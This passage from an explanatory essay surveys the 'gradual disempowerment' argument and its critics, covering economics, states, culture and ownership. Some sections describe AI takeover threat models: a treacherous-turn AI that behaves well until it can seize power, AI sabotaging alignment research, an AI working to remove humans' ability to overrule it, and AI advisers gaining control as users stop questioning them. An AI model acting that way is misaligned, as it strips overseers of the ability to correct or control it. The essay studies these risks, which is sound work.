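Critch's explanation for why nobody would stop this had changed since 2021. He now put much of the blame on "successionism", the acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. People might accept this because they care only about their own projects, because they are angry at what humanity has done, or because they think of AI as humanity's children. Critch expected 1–10% of people to tolerate the process and gain power from it until they died too. Obedient AI would not help, because it would also obey them. He based this view partly on conversations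 with hundreds of colleagues, which led him to judge that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, were comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals.

Those conversations are weak evidence about anyone outside the field, and they don't explain how such a small minority would prevail. One commenter pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. On this view, the difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and that a particular policy would prevent it, and AI could help with both. If the slow process took many years, people would have time to use that help.

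Another commenter on the post, now called *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, questioned whether the two routes were separate. The commenter argued that any AI powerful enough to cause extinction through loss of control within a decade would bring technologies that could kill everyone quickly, and that if people kept control of such AI, someone would use those technologies, deliberately or accidentally, and destroy humanity before a slow industrial process could.

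Critch replied by stating how he had counted each case:

- If people lose control of an AGI and this leads to extinction, it belongs to the 35%.
- If there is no such loss of control, and people die out through industrial dehumanisation driven by successionism, it belongs to the additional 50%.
- If people lose control of an AGI and it then kills them through industrial dehumanisation, it belongs to the 35%, because after the loss of control nobody could have prevented the rest.

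The two figures therefore cover separate futures, and Critch could add them to get 85%. He agreed with the commenter about the near term. If everyone were dead by 2035, he thought loss of control would be the more likely cause. Most of the 50% concerned a slower process that might not finish until 2050.

The third rule excludes cases in which an uncontrolled AGI built the machine economy, so Critch's full probability that such an economy will slowly push people out would be higher than 50%. The 50% also excludes futures in which people survive without influence. Critch gave humanity a 15% chance of surviving, but did not say how much of that 15% consisted of futures in which people are in charge.

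## January 2025: the argument that named gradual disempowerment

At the end of January 2025, three months after Critch published his two estimates, Kulveit and five colleagues named the slow route "gradual disempowerment" and gave a more general explanation of it. One of the six, David Krueger, had written ARCHES with Critch in 2020. Earlier writers mostly started with AI systems, or with companies that AI would run, and worked out what these might do to people. Kulveit and colleagues started with the present. They argued that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they have always needed people to run them. If AI ends that need, people might permanently lose their influence, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

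### The six claims

The argument has six steps:

1. Large societal systems, such as governments and economies, serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep them that way. People deliberately influence them, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
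4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people would probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. That would be an existential catastrophe.

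In the first claim, Kulveit and colleagues call the systems "fairly aligned", meaning that the systems broadly encourage and produce what people prefer. Like ARCHES, they apply the word "aligned" to a whole economy. The claim is easy to dispute. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property and revoked rights, and that ideologies have led people to commit genocide. One could also argue that economies were never aligned with people and merely benefited them as a side effect. But the rest of the argument requires only the weaker claim that these systems would treat people worse if they did not depend on people.

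### Why institutions have needed people

Suppose a company owns a mine where most adults in the nearby town work. They can influence the company on purpose by going on strike or by electing a council that taxes it. The company also has reasons to look after the town out of self-interest. It needs miners who are healthy and can read a safety manual, so it helps to pay for a clinic and a school, and the miners' wages keep the shops open.

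Then the company replaces the miners with machines. The clinic becomes a cost with no return. The miners still have the right to strike, but a strike wouldn't stop the mine. The council can still tax the mine, but the company no longer cares whether the townspeople are angry.

In the paper's terms, strikes and votes are explicit ways of aligning the company with the town, and the company's need for miners is an implicit one. The example also shows the reasoning behind the third claim, that both would weaken. Many explicit methods work partly because somebody needs the people who use them.

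*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post Kulveit wrote that February, puts the point more strongly. It attributes most of civilisation's alignment with people to the fact that they are extremely useful to economies and states and are the medium in which culture evolves. The word "most" makes this a claim about the relative size of two causes, which is hard to test. Pensions, for example, can be read as evidence for or against it. Rich countries spend a large part of their budgets on people who will never work again, which looks like a counterexample. But pensioners vote, and today's workers expect to retire and have parents who already have, so pensions might survive only because the state still needs the workers. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they say that implicit alignment is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without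 it.

The fourth claim is about harm that people already do to one another. A gym might make money from members who forget to cancel. A human manager can invent only so many obstacles to cancelling, and some of the staff will quietly help a member who asks. An AI system could design a different obstacle for each member, and no staff member would be there to help. The gym would have the same incentives as before, but it could act on them much more effectively.

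### The economy

Economists can measure a country's output by what people and organisations spend or by what they earn. In the United States, household spending is close to 70% of output by the first method, and pay for work is around 60% by the second. Household spending gives consumers a large say in what the economy produces. Most households get most of their money from wages, so they have this influence mainly because employers need their labour.

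Earlier machines took over some tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it may eventually compete with people in almost every kind of mental work, including management, which would leave displaced workers with few other jobs to move to. They give several reasons why companies would replace people with AI. A company that insists on human decisions will be slower than its competitors. It takes decades to raise and train an engineer, but a company can copy an AI engineer for the cost of computing power. Employers must also follow rules on wages, safety and social insurance that do not apply to software. People may also act on the change before it arrives. If students expect AI to do most legal work in ten years, fewer will study law, and firms will then have to rely on AI even if it turns out slightly worse than expected.

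The paper argues that without unprecedented redistribution, a falling labour share also reduces households' power as consumers. What this does and doesn't imply can be shown with a simple invented economy in which households spend all their pay and a quarter of the income from owning companies, land and machines.

| | Today | After automation, same output | After automation, ten times the output |
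|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pay for work | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| Income from ownership | 40 | 90 | 900 |
| Household spending | 70 | 32.5 | 325 |
| Households' share of all spending | 70% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

In both automated economies, households' share of spending falls by more than half. The rest goes to governments and to investment, such as power stations, data centres and mines that supply other companies. A business that wants to grow has less reason to consider what people want to buy. But in the last column, households spend more than four times as much as today, and even total wages are two-thirds higher. People can lose most of their influence over an economy while getting richer from it, which would make the loss easy to overlook.

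The table leaves out who owns the companies. Most people would gain from the change if ownership were widespread, but narrow ownership might make a few people enormously powerful. One of the main disputes about the paper became whether the owners would keep control of companies that AI runs.

### Culture

The paper treats culture, which includes beliefs, customs, stories and art, as something that evolves. People produce many variants, copy some and forget the others. Until recently, people did all of this themselves, which loosely limited how harmful a culture could become. The limit did not prevent murderous ideologies, but a culture that killed everyone who carried it could not survive. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand followers in nineteenth-century America and have almost none today. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a response sceptical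 of much of the argument, calls it "a great point" that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive.

AI can take part at each stage. One system can write a song and another can decide who hears it, and neither has to share the listeners' interests. People's tastes still matter as long as people are the audience, but the change is larger when AI systems are the audience too. If trading programs, AI managers and AI officials learn from one another's messages, a habit or belief can spread among them without any person finding it useful, and harming people would not make it die out.

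AI could also change culture faster than people can adapt. Societies often learn to handle harmful novelties, but it can take decades, as it did with cigarettes. If new forms of persuasion or companionship appeared every month, people might not have time to develop customs for dealing with one before the next arrived. An AI companion that never gets bored might also draw people away from the friendships and associations through which they organise.

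Of the three systems, culture seems the least likely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Voters who spend all evening with AI entertainment will still notice if they can't afford food, and a politician can still promise to feed them. AI-made culture seems more likely to make people accept a comfortable loss of influence. It might lead them to believe, for example, that human judges are unreliable and that giving AI systems legal rights is fair.

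### States

States have needed their citizens for taxes, security and administration. A government that depends on income tax has to keep people working, and people who pay for a government tend to demand a say in it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens.

Their historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from a natural resource such as oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, does not tax its citizens' wages, gives them free health care, and has no elected national legislature. Norway, the obvious exception, was a firmly established democracy when companies found oil off its coast in 1969 and has remained one. That is encouraging for countries that are democracies before AI transforms their economies. But Norwegians still work and pay income tax, so Norway is not a test of what happens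 when a state no longer needs its citizens' labour at all.

Even an oil state needs soldiers and police, and they can disobey. In August 1991, hardline officials who had seized power in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within days. An army of robots that obeyed its commanders would remove this check on rulers. Whether such robots count as well aligned depends on whose instructions they are supposed to follow.

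People also have a less visible influence on the state through administering it. A state that runs on human officials can do only what people can think of and are willing to carry out. A clerk who considers a rule cruel may apply it slowly or find an exception, while an AI system might apply it to everyone within hours. As AI comes to draft and interpret the law as well, the law may become too complicated for people to understand. A man who loses a benefit might have the right to appeal, but if the relevant rules ran to 40,000 pages, he would need an AI lawyer to tell him whether he has a case and could not check its answer.

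Elections could continue throughout, but they work only if officials carry out the results. One reason officials do so is that large numbers of angry citizens can stop work, refuse to pay taxes or refuse to enforce orders. If a government no longer needed citizens' work, taxes or enforcement, only habit, law and conscience would lead it to respect the vote. These have often been enough for long periods, but the paper contains no estimate of how long they would last on their own.

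### How a failure in one system spreads

If the economy alone began to harm people, they could use the state to correct it. According to the fifth claim, this might not work because companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Looser rules then let them automate more, which gives them more money to spend. Meanwhile, people who have lost their wages have less money for campaigns of their own.

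Attempts to repair one system can also move the burden to another. The paper's main example is redistribution. In the mining town, the council might tax the machines and pay every household a comfortable income, which would solve the immediate problem. But the households would now depend on a council that doesn't need their work, so they couldn't threaten to withhold it if the council stopped listening. Redistribution therefore protects people only if the state remains responsive, and it makes them much more dependent on the state just as the state becomes less dependent on them. Giving each household shares in the mine would help, because the households would own something, but their ownership would be worth only as much as the courts' willingness to enforce it.

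Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the gradual disempowerment paper, like Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, considers only feedback that makes the danger worse. Jedlička argues that large technological changes provoke movements, counter-movements and open conflict, which can slow or reverse the process. People react to what they believe a technology will do, just as customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could produce strong opposition long before most jobs had disappeared.

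This criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise to stop the process, and answer "not necessarily". They also include one effect of expectations, since students who avoid law school because of AI help bring about the future they expect. But they describe the forces that would push people out in much more detail than those that would push back. They show that reinforcing loops are plausible but not how strong they are, and their conclusion depends heavily on that strength.

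Suppose automation reduces people's influence from 100 points to 90. If the resulting political and cultural changes take away another 5 points, which lead to a loss of 2.5, and so on, the total loss approaches 20 points. If each loss is instead nine-tenths of the one before, the total approaches 100, and people lose all their influence. Resistance of the kind Jedlička describes might keep the loss closer to 20 points than 100, though conflict could also speed up the process. For example, a government that feared an uprising would have another reason to replace its soldiers with machines.

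### When is lost influence a catastrophe?

Disempowerment could be relative, where people stay well off but have a smaller share of influence, or absolute, where they can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer, but companies mostly serve other companies | People can't afford enough food, energy or land |
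| Culture | People enjoy a culture that AI systems mostly produce | Culture harms people and leaves them unable to act together |
| State | The state provides good services but ignores its citizens' views | Citizens can't defend their rights or protect themselves |

One can lead to the other. In the tenfold economy above, total wages rise by two-thirds. If automated companies also wanted the land under people's homes and rents tripled, a household that spent the same share of its pay on rent could afford only a little over half as much space. People could buy more of most goods but would have less housing, which they can't do without.

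Kulveit and colleagues go further and say that gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because it would be global and permanent and because people need substantial resources to flourish. Economic growth weakens the point about resources. If world output grew a hundredfold and prices did not change, giving everyone today's average standard of living would take only 1% of that output. But the supply of clean air and farmland would not grow a hundredfold, so their prices might rise steeply. And even a very small expense goes unpaid if nobody in control wants to pay it. The argument that disempowerment could lead to extinction is therefore strongest where people have lost almost all their influence and nothing with influence cares about them.

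If humanity survives, losing the ability to direct events is a catastrophe only if the loss is permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide this route into three steps: people transfer important decisions to AI, they gradually lose their ability to direct events, and the realistic ways of regaining it disappear. They stress that each step needs its own evidence. Handing over decisions is not in itself a catastrophe if people can still revise the arrangement or replace the systems.

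The 2025 paper's case is strongest for the first two steps. For the third, it relies on the loops between the systems and on a contrast with the past. Oppressive states and failing economies used to collapse eventually if they did not meet basic human needs, because they depended on people to function. A system that runs on machines could neglect people indefinitely without breaking down. This removes one historical reason to expect recovery, but it does not rule out others, such as a reform movement that succeeds while people still have votes, property and an army that listens to them.

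People also disagree about values. In a comment on the day the paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful disempowerment of humanity could be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy after the industrial revolution, which few people regret. The aristocrats, though, lost their power to other humans. Someone who thinks AI systems could lead lives that matter as much as ours might accept the comparison, while someone who defines an existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's own potential has reason to reject it. They could still disagree even if they expected exactly the same events. 80,000 Hours is cautious on this point and describes the result as "potentially" an existential catastrophe.

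### Four kinds of remedy

The first kind of remedy is measurement. Governments could track how much of the economy AI accounts for, how many major decisions companies leave to it, how much popular culture it produces and whether people can still understand new laws. Existing statistics are a poor guide because they usually count income from AI as income from capital, along with rents and the profits of ordinary machines. Better figures would give warning but would not change anyone's incentives.

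A second kind of measure would limit how much influence AI systems can acquire. For example, laws could require human decisions in courts or the armed forces and could stop AI systems from owning property. Taxes on income from AI could pay for work and institutions that include people. These measures impose costs on whoever adopts them, so companies have a reason to move to countries with looser rules, as they do in Critch's story about banks.

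Kulveit and colleagues also suggest remedies that would strengthen people's own influence: faster and more representative forms of democracy, AI systems whose outputs people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests. A delegate could help with the appeal of the man who lost his benefit, and could tell him months in advance that a proposed rule would affect him. But it would have to serve him faithfully, so delegates depend on progress in ordinary alignment. They might also widen the gap between richer people and everyone else if richer people could buy better ones.

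The fourth kind is research into keeping a whole civilisation, including its interacting companies, states and AI systems, aligned with people. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for a better understanding of how such systems behave but proposes no method for achieving this alignment. Economics, political science and ecology each study part of the problem, but none has dealt with a society in which people might be unnecessary.

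Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they write that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Most of the remedies need a responsive state, but they expect the state to stop responding as disempowerment proceeds. This is a reason to act early, while citizens still have the leverage to get such laws passed. Acting early would also require the countries with the most to gain from AI to accept limits before the harm was obvious.

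### What the paper added

Much of the story was familiar by 2025 from ARCHES, Critch's production web and Kasirzadeh's account of damage that spreads between institutions.

ARCHES explained why people would lose their bargaining power in markets. Gradual Disempowerment, in its account of implicit alignment, applied the same reasoning to soldiers, taxpayers and the people who sustain a culture. It also explained why technology's long record of benefiting people might be a poor guide to the future. Earlier inventions changed which human work was necessary, so their record is weak evidence about inventions that make most of it unnecessary.

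Shulman had argued against Critch that governments would step in once they understood the danger. Kulveit and colleagues treated the economy, culture and the state as linked systems, which let them reply, in effect, that the process creating the danger would also change what governments want.

The 2025 paper's scenario did not depend on power-seeking AI, which was less new than the paper's reception might suggest, since the production web did not depend on it either. But Christiano and DeepMind's researchers had both classed such scenarios as alignment failures, while the 2025 paper attributed the danger to the incentives of companies and states. Its use of Christiano's 2019 post was less careful. It cited the post as a case against sudden disempowerment, although Part II ends with a sudden loss of control.

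Readers disagreed about how much of this was a separate danger. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the paper as further support for Christiano's prediction that humanity might go out "with a whimper". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise compares one version of the argument to Christiano's, and treats the idea mainly as a useful way to think about misalignment and about small groups of people seizing power. A forecaster who agrees with that view has less reason to count gradual disempowerment separately in their risk estimate.

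In July 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main academic meetings, published an eleven-page version as a position paper, a category for arguments about what the field should do. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in the title that humanity "faces existential risk", but in the abstract they still wrote that the process "could" lead to an effectively irreversible loss of influence.

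"Gradual Disempowerment" calls the risk that people will eventually be disempowered "substantial", but gives no end date and no probability of its own. It says only that extinction could plausibly follow. The estimate it reports, Critch's from October 2024, covers only extinction. A reader who took "substantial" to mean 20%, and thought half of such futures would be existential catastrophes, would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 10%. Another who took it to mean 5%, and thought one such future in five would be a catastrophe, would put it at 1%.

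## 2025 and 2026: can people lose influence to AI that does what it is told?

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to keep people in charge, and most of the debate about their paper has been over that claim. If they are right, some futures in which developers solve alignment are still dangerous. Otherwise, gradual disempowerment is one possible result of misaligned AI, and estimates of the risk from misalignment already include it.

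### Advisers that tell the truth

The researcher Tom Davidson set out the main objection in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He estimated that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. Like Shulman in 2021, he argued that if developers had solved alignment, truthful AI advisers would warn these people in time. Davidson expected them to manage to change course because there are few of them and AI could help them negotiate. They would also deal with one another for years, so each could punish a rival who broke an agreement. He guessed that futures in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment were about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

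He also thought that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good for people, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly separates control over AI systems from control over the things people care about. For example, a patient who can't understand a surgeon's decisions still has some control over her health if the surgeon wants what she wants and she can go to another hospital.

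A LessWrong commenter argued that "corrigible" AI would solve the problem, meaning AI that works as an extension of its user, like a prosthetic leg. The commenter compared an independent agent to servants carrying the user in a sedan chair. With corrigible AI, people's own abilities would grow along with their AI. The commenter admitted that nobody yet has a technical plan for building such AI.

One of the 2025 paper's co-authors replied that even perfectly aligned personal AI might not solve problems that require many people to act together. The co-author was unsure and said the answer depended on whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter at once. In an arms race, better diplomats might find a settlement, or they might rush to commit to threats they can't withdraw. A country with weaker AI might reject any complicated deal because it expected to lose power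 under the terms.

The co-author also imagined monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city, with human representatives who work loyally for them. Other people in the city care only about growth. The representatives can see what is happening, but they earn less than people who work for themselves, and the monkeys eventually have to sell the forest and go broke paying rent. The monkeys lose despite their loyal representatives because most of the city's residents don't work for them.

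Davidson found another obstacle to agreement while trying to argue the other side. Before two countries can trust a deal, each needs evidence that the other's AI will keep it. One country's AI would have to inspect the other's code and training data, but the other country will refuse because the inspecting AI might pass on secrets.

Leaders might also understand the danger and accept it. Another co-author suggested that a ruler might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI do as it pleases afterwards. Rivals would have to make similar bargains to keep up. Davidson answered that the ruler could leave power to an AI that represented human interests, so the scenario still seemed to require misalignment. The co-author disagreed, but raised a more serious worry that aligned AI might perform much worse than unaligned AI. Companies under pressure would then know how to align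 their systems and choose not to. Whether that counts as having "solved alignment" depends partly on how the term is defined.

Relying on advice can also change the person who receives it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that a system that can only talk gains control as its user stops second-guessing it. A safety check before launch might establish that no single answer can do much harm, but the harm an answer can do depends on how readily the user follows it, which changes with use. A minister who rejects half of an AI's proposals in the first year and none in the tenth has given it far more power without granting any new permission. This may do no harm if the AI is aligned, but the minister has lost the habit of questioning its proposals, which would reveal a problem.

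*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI directed at human welfare could rationally work to remove people's ability to overrule it, even without competitive pressure. A human veto can interrupt almost any plan, including one to make people better off. This supports the commenter's emphasis on corrigibility, because an AI that pursues people's welfare won't necessarily keep them in charge. But GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence even to systems they can switch off, since an off switch gives a company little protection if using it means bankruptcy.

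The disputed premise is that well-informed leaders could coordinate. Researchers could test part of it with bargaining games in which every player has an AI adviser. Davidson's argument would be weaker if players reached fewer agreements as their advisers became more capable. Real governments and companies would provide better evidence if those with the best advisers agreed to limit their own use of AI and kept to the agreement.

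### Whose instructions?

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, published in February 2025, Kulveit questioned the picture of an AI that serves "you". Large companies and governments will build the most capable systems, which will probably not be people's personal representatives. By then, those institutions will have used weaker AI for years and will need people less. Even if alignment were solved technically, somebody would still have to decide whose wishes the AI should follow, and Kulveit expected that decision to come out of the same economic and political process that was making people less relevant.

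In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit said that the answer depended on what "aligned" meant. He thought people could still lose power to AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He agreed that they would not if "aligned" meant that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. That second meaning makes the objection nearly true by definition. But they disagreed about more than the definition, since Davidson replied that even under the first meaning he was much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

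Kulveit gave the example of an AI working for the American government. If it serves the state in general, officials may end up approving decisions they have no real part in. If it serves the president personally instead, the country moves from a republic towards a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. He used the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, to show how formal power can become empty. Its predecessors collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money.

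Davidson asked why the people in charge would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would neglect the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Another commenter objected that British kings lost power through violence or the threat of it. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, the American colonies won independence in a war, and after the French beheaded Louis XVI, later British kings had good reason to give way peacefully. On that reading, the AI equivalent would be systems violently taking over some countries and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to a sudden takeover.

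The same commenter thought ideas had played a smaller part. The French court read Voltaire, who was wittier than anyone defending the aristocracy. AI could make wit so abundant that this advantage disappears. Even if groups that favour people paid for only 1% of the AI systems producing culture, their work might still be about as engaging as everyone else's. Kulveit thought culture forms people's preferences. He said that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, with almost no money, influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, although people already own the companies that produce clickbait.

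In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud gave another reason to doubt that ordinary citizens would have strong representatives. He predicted that governments would keep the best models for themselves and would not let citizens have AI capable of organising a coup or a really effective protest. He thought governments would have a motive to do this because people without jobs would have much more time to protest, and their incomes would depend on winning a larger share of state payments.

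All this makes a strong case that most people could lose influence to obedient AI, but a much weaker case that the people giving the orders could. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argued that the result would usually not be an existential catastrophe, because a few people with greatly enhanced abilities would still decide what happened. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would still be an existential catastrophe, but a forecaster may already have counted it as a human seizure of power.

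Kulveit and Davidson disagree about whether the heads of an institution can redirect its AI when their wishes conflict with the institution's interests. One could look for cases where a minister or chief executive ordered a change that made the organisation less competitive, and see whether the change lasted. If such orders regularly had no lasting effect once they passed through AI-run procedures, Kulveit's view would look much stronger.

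### Shell games, and leaving the problem for later

Kulveit's February post was mainly about how people responded to the argument in conversation. In a "shell game", they move the problem to a part of society they are not discussing. An economist who hears that people will lose their wages answers that the state will redistribute income. If told that the state may stop responding to citizens, the economist says that democratic culture will prevent this, and if culture seems unreliable, the economist might suggest an economic remedy. Each answer is reasonable, but the economy, the state and culture may all weaken for the same reason, which is that they depend less on people.

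How much this matters depends on whether the failures are linked. Suppose the economy, the state and culture could each protect people without the other two, and each has a 20% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 0.8% if the failures are independent, but 20% if a single cause makes them fail together. Davidson accepted that the three are connected but argued that this might help people, since all three serve people fairly well today and might keep one another that way. A reader of Kulveit's post asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another reader answered that the people who contribute often love those who don't, but doubted that this would protect people once AI had made everyone nearly useless.

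Kulveit described a different response, the "flinch", in which intelligent people followed the argument and then changed the subject to something more familiar, such as whether machines will ever give better massages. He attributed some of this to incentives, since AI companies and safety researchers had built their plans and careers around technical risks. He also thought fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously. One alignment researcher partly confirmed Kulveit's account in a comment, saying he knew of no way to refute the concern but felt an impulse to dismiss it because he had many ideas for technical work and none for this problem.

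Others thought Kulveit was psychoanalysing people who simply disagreed. One reader had stopped at the summary because it conflicted with their expectations that AI would advance faster, power would be more concentrated and alignment would be hard. Another asked for detailed examples of possible futures, which would let sceptics point to the step they rejected. That seems fair, since we can learn little about whether an argument is sound from people's motives for ignoring it.

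Some alignment researchers also told Kulveit that if anyone could solve the problem, future aligned AI would. Davidson made a more careful case for waiting. He argued that a gradual process gives people time to study it as it happens, with AI to help. Like Shulman in 2019, he also doubted that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. He expected millions of AIs doing research, thinking over a hundred times faster than people, to either keep improving alignment or sabotage the work, and sabotage would be the familiar threat of a power-seeking AI. He allowed for an exception if alignment keeps getting harder as AI becomes more capable, or if companies have little commercial reason to work on it.

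*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control may decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority. Waiting is therefore safe only if people detect the loss while they can still reverse it. Running a ministry without its AI for a month each year would help show whether they can. If this drill got harder each year while the ministry's published performance kept improving, waiting would be a bad plan.

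### Cowen's checks and balances

In *Gradual Empowerment?*, published within weeks of the paper, the economist Tyler Cowen called the paper "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" but was "very far from convinced". He asked when humans had ever been in control. He also expected many people to own AI, given how cheaply developers were copying the Chinese model DeepSeek, and thought such wide ownership would produce plenty of checks and balances.

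Cowen's main argument was about collusion. A single person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, with or without AI, but this rarely matters because societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. Cowen saw no argument that a critical mass of AI systems would collude against people. Chinese and American systems seemed unlikely to collude with each other, and rich people don't collude much across borders either. He thought a serious model of worldwide collusion would point to "checks and balances forever".

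Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require AI systems to collude. A worker whom one employer treats badly can go to another, because other employers want the work. If every employer separately decides that a machine is better value, the worker has nowhere to go. The United States had more than 20 million horses in 1915 and only about 3 million horses and mules in 1960, after farmers and hauliers had each decided to buy an engine. Unlike horses, however, people can vote and own shares, and Cowen expected them to own plenty of AI. His point about control also matters less than it seems, because the 2025 argument requires only that institutions treat people better while they need them.

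Cowen disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether rivalry among the powerful protects people who have nothing to offer any of them. Cowen's view would gain support if AI companies and governments competed for the loyalty of people whose work they no longer needed, for instance by offering better terms than their rivals. If these companies and governments competed only for electricity and chips, that would support Kulveit and colleagues.

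### Would owning the machines be enough?

If machines do all the work, their owners receive all the income, and today the owners are people. Davidson thought this would keep people powerful as a group. Their AI could invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, they are easy to copy, so competition might push their wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. The post *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also predicts that owners will keep their power, but warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste that has less reason to care about everyone else.

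The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued against relying on ownership, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He compared humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force. Millidge gave five reasons why people might follow them:

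- The most valuable kind of capital changes, as it did from farmland to factories.
- Nobody can buy a share of everything, and much of the growth happens in new firms that outsiders can't invest in.
- Owners can't predict what a new venture is worth, so they charge too little for their capital and others keep part of the gain.
- These small losses compound, and they compound sooner when growth is fast.
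- Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders, who have little say in how it runs.

To illustrate the fourth reason with numbers, suppose people start with all the capital, and all capital earns enough to double each period, but part of people's gains goes to independent AI systems. After ten doublings, the economy is about a thousand times larger.

| Part of people's gains that goes to AI systems | People's share of capital at the end | People's capital, compared with the start |
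|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 970 times |
| 10% | 60% | about 610 times |
| 50% | 6% | about 58 times |

Millidge is right that any loss reduces people's share, but a 1% loss would matter only after enormous growth. He thought established owners have historically captured less than half of new value, which would put people near the bottom row. They would be far richer than today but own very little of the economy, as he expected. He also thought their political power would outlast their economic power.

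The historical comparison is ambiguous. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Millidge's post, one reader pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families who survived, and leaves out the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles among 170 to 190 million people, and very few of their descendants now live on land rents. Duvenaud also used the comparison in his interview, but conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not collect a small rent forever. He expected the real danger to come much later, when land or energy became scarce and a family's acre could support millions of digital minds instead.

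A larger problem with using Millidge's argument in this dispute is that his newcomers are independent AI systems that accumulate their own money. Another reader observed that with strong alignment, people would resemble aristocrats who owned a share of the capital and had the same share of industrialists and workers completely devoted to them. These owners would have no trouble with disloyal managers and would know as much as their competitors. Millidge himself thought companies had little direct incentive to build independent agents, though he feared that economic pressure might slowly give AI more autonomy. His post is therefore better evidence about AI that stops serving its owners than about AI that does what it is told.

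Kulveit and a colleague argued that even if AI is obedient, owners still depend on the state to enforce their property rights, and have nothing to fall back on if the state stops doing so. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. The two also pointed out that many people cannot buy the assets that grow fastest. In an example from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the sultan of Oman could invest in the AI company xAI, while an American with an ordinary retirement account had no direct way to do so. A reader of Davidson's post replied that rules on who can invest would also exclude most AI systems, so they would concentrate wealth among certain people without moving it to machines.

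*Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that under full automation, a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht examines the assumptions this conclusion requires, including how easily machines can replace workers and how quickly equipment wears out. This debate is about how people would divide the income from capital, and even a very unequal division could leave people as a group receiving all of it.

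The remaining dispute is whether legal owners who contribute nothing can still direct what they own. If shareholders repeatedly overruled AI-run management and got their way, that would be evidence against Millidge's scenario. His scenario would become much more likely if a country allowed AI systems to own property in their own right.

### Would there be time for a gradual process?

People who expect a sudden AI takeover often think it will happen before gradual disempowerment can. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, Scott Alexander's first reason to doubt a future ruled by the owners of capital is that AI might kill everyone. Kulveit accepted much of this. He thought the risk of a rapid loss of control was "unacceptably high" and that gradual disempowerment was most relevant in worlds where that didn't happen first. Duvenaud likewise wrote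 that work on the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power, was still underfunded. In the same comment he called gradual disempowerment "perhaps a subset or extension" of the alignment problem.

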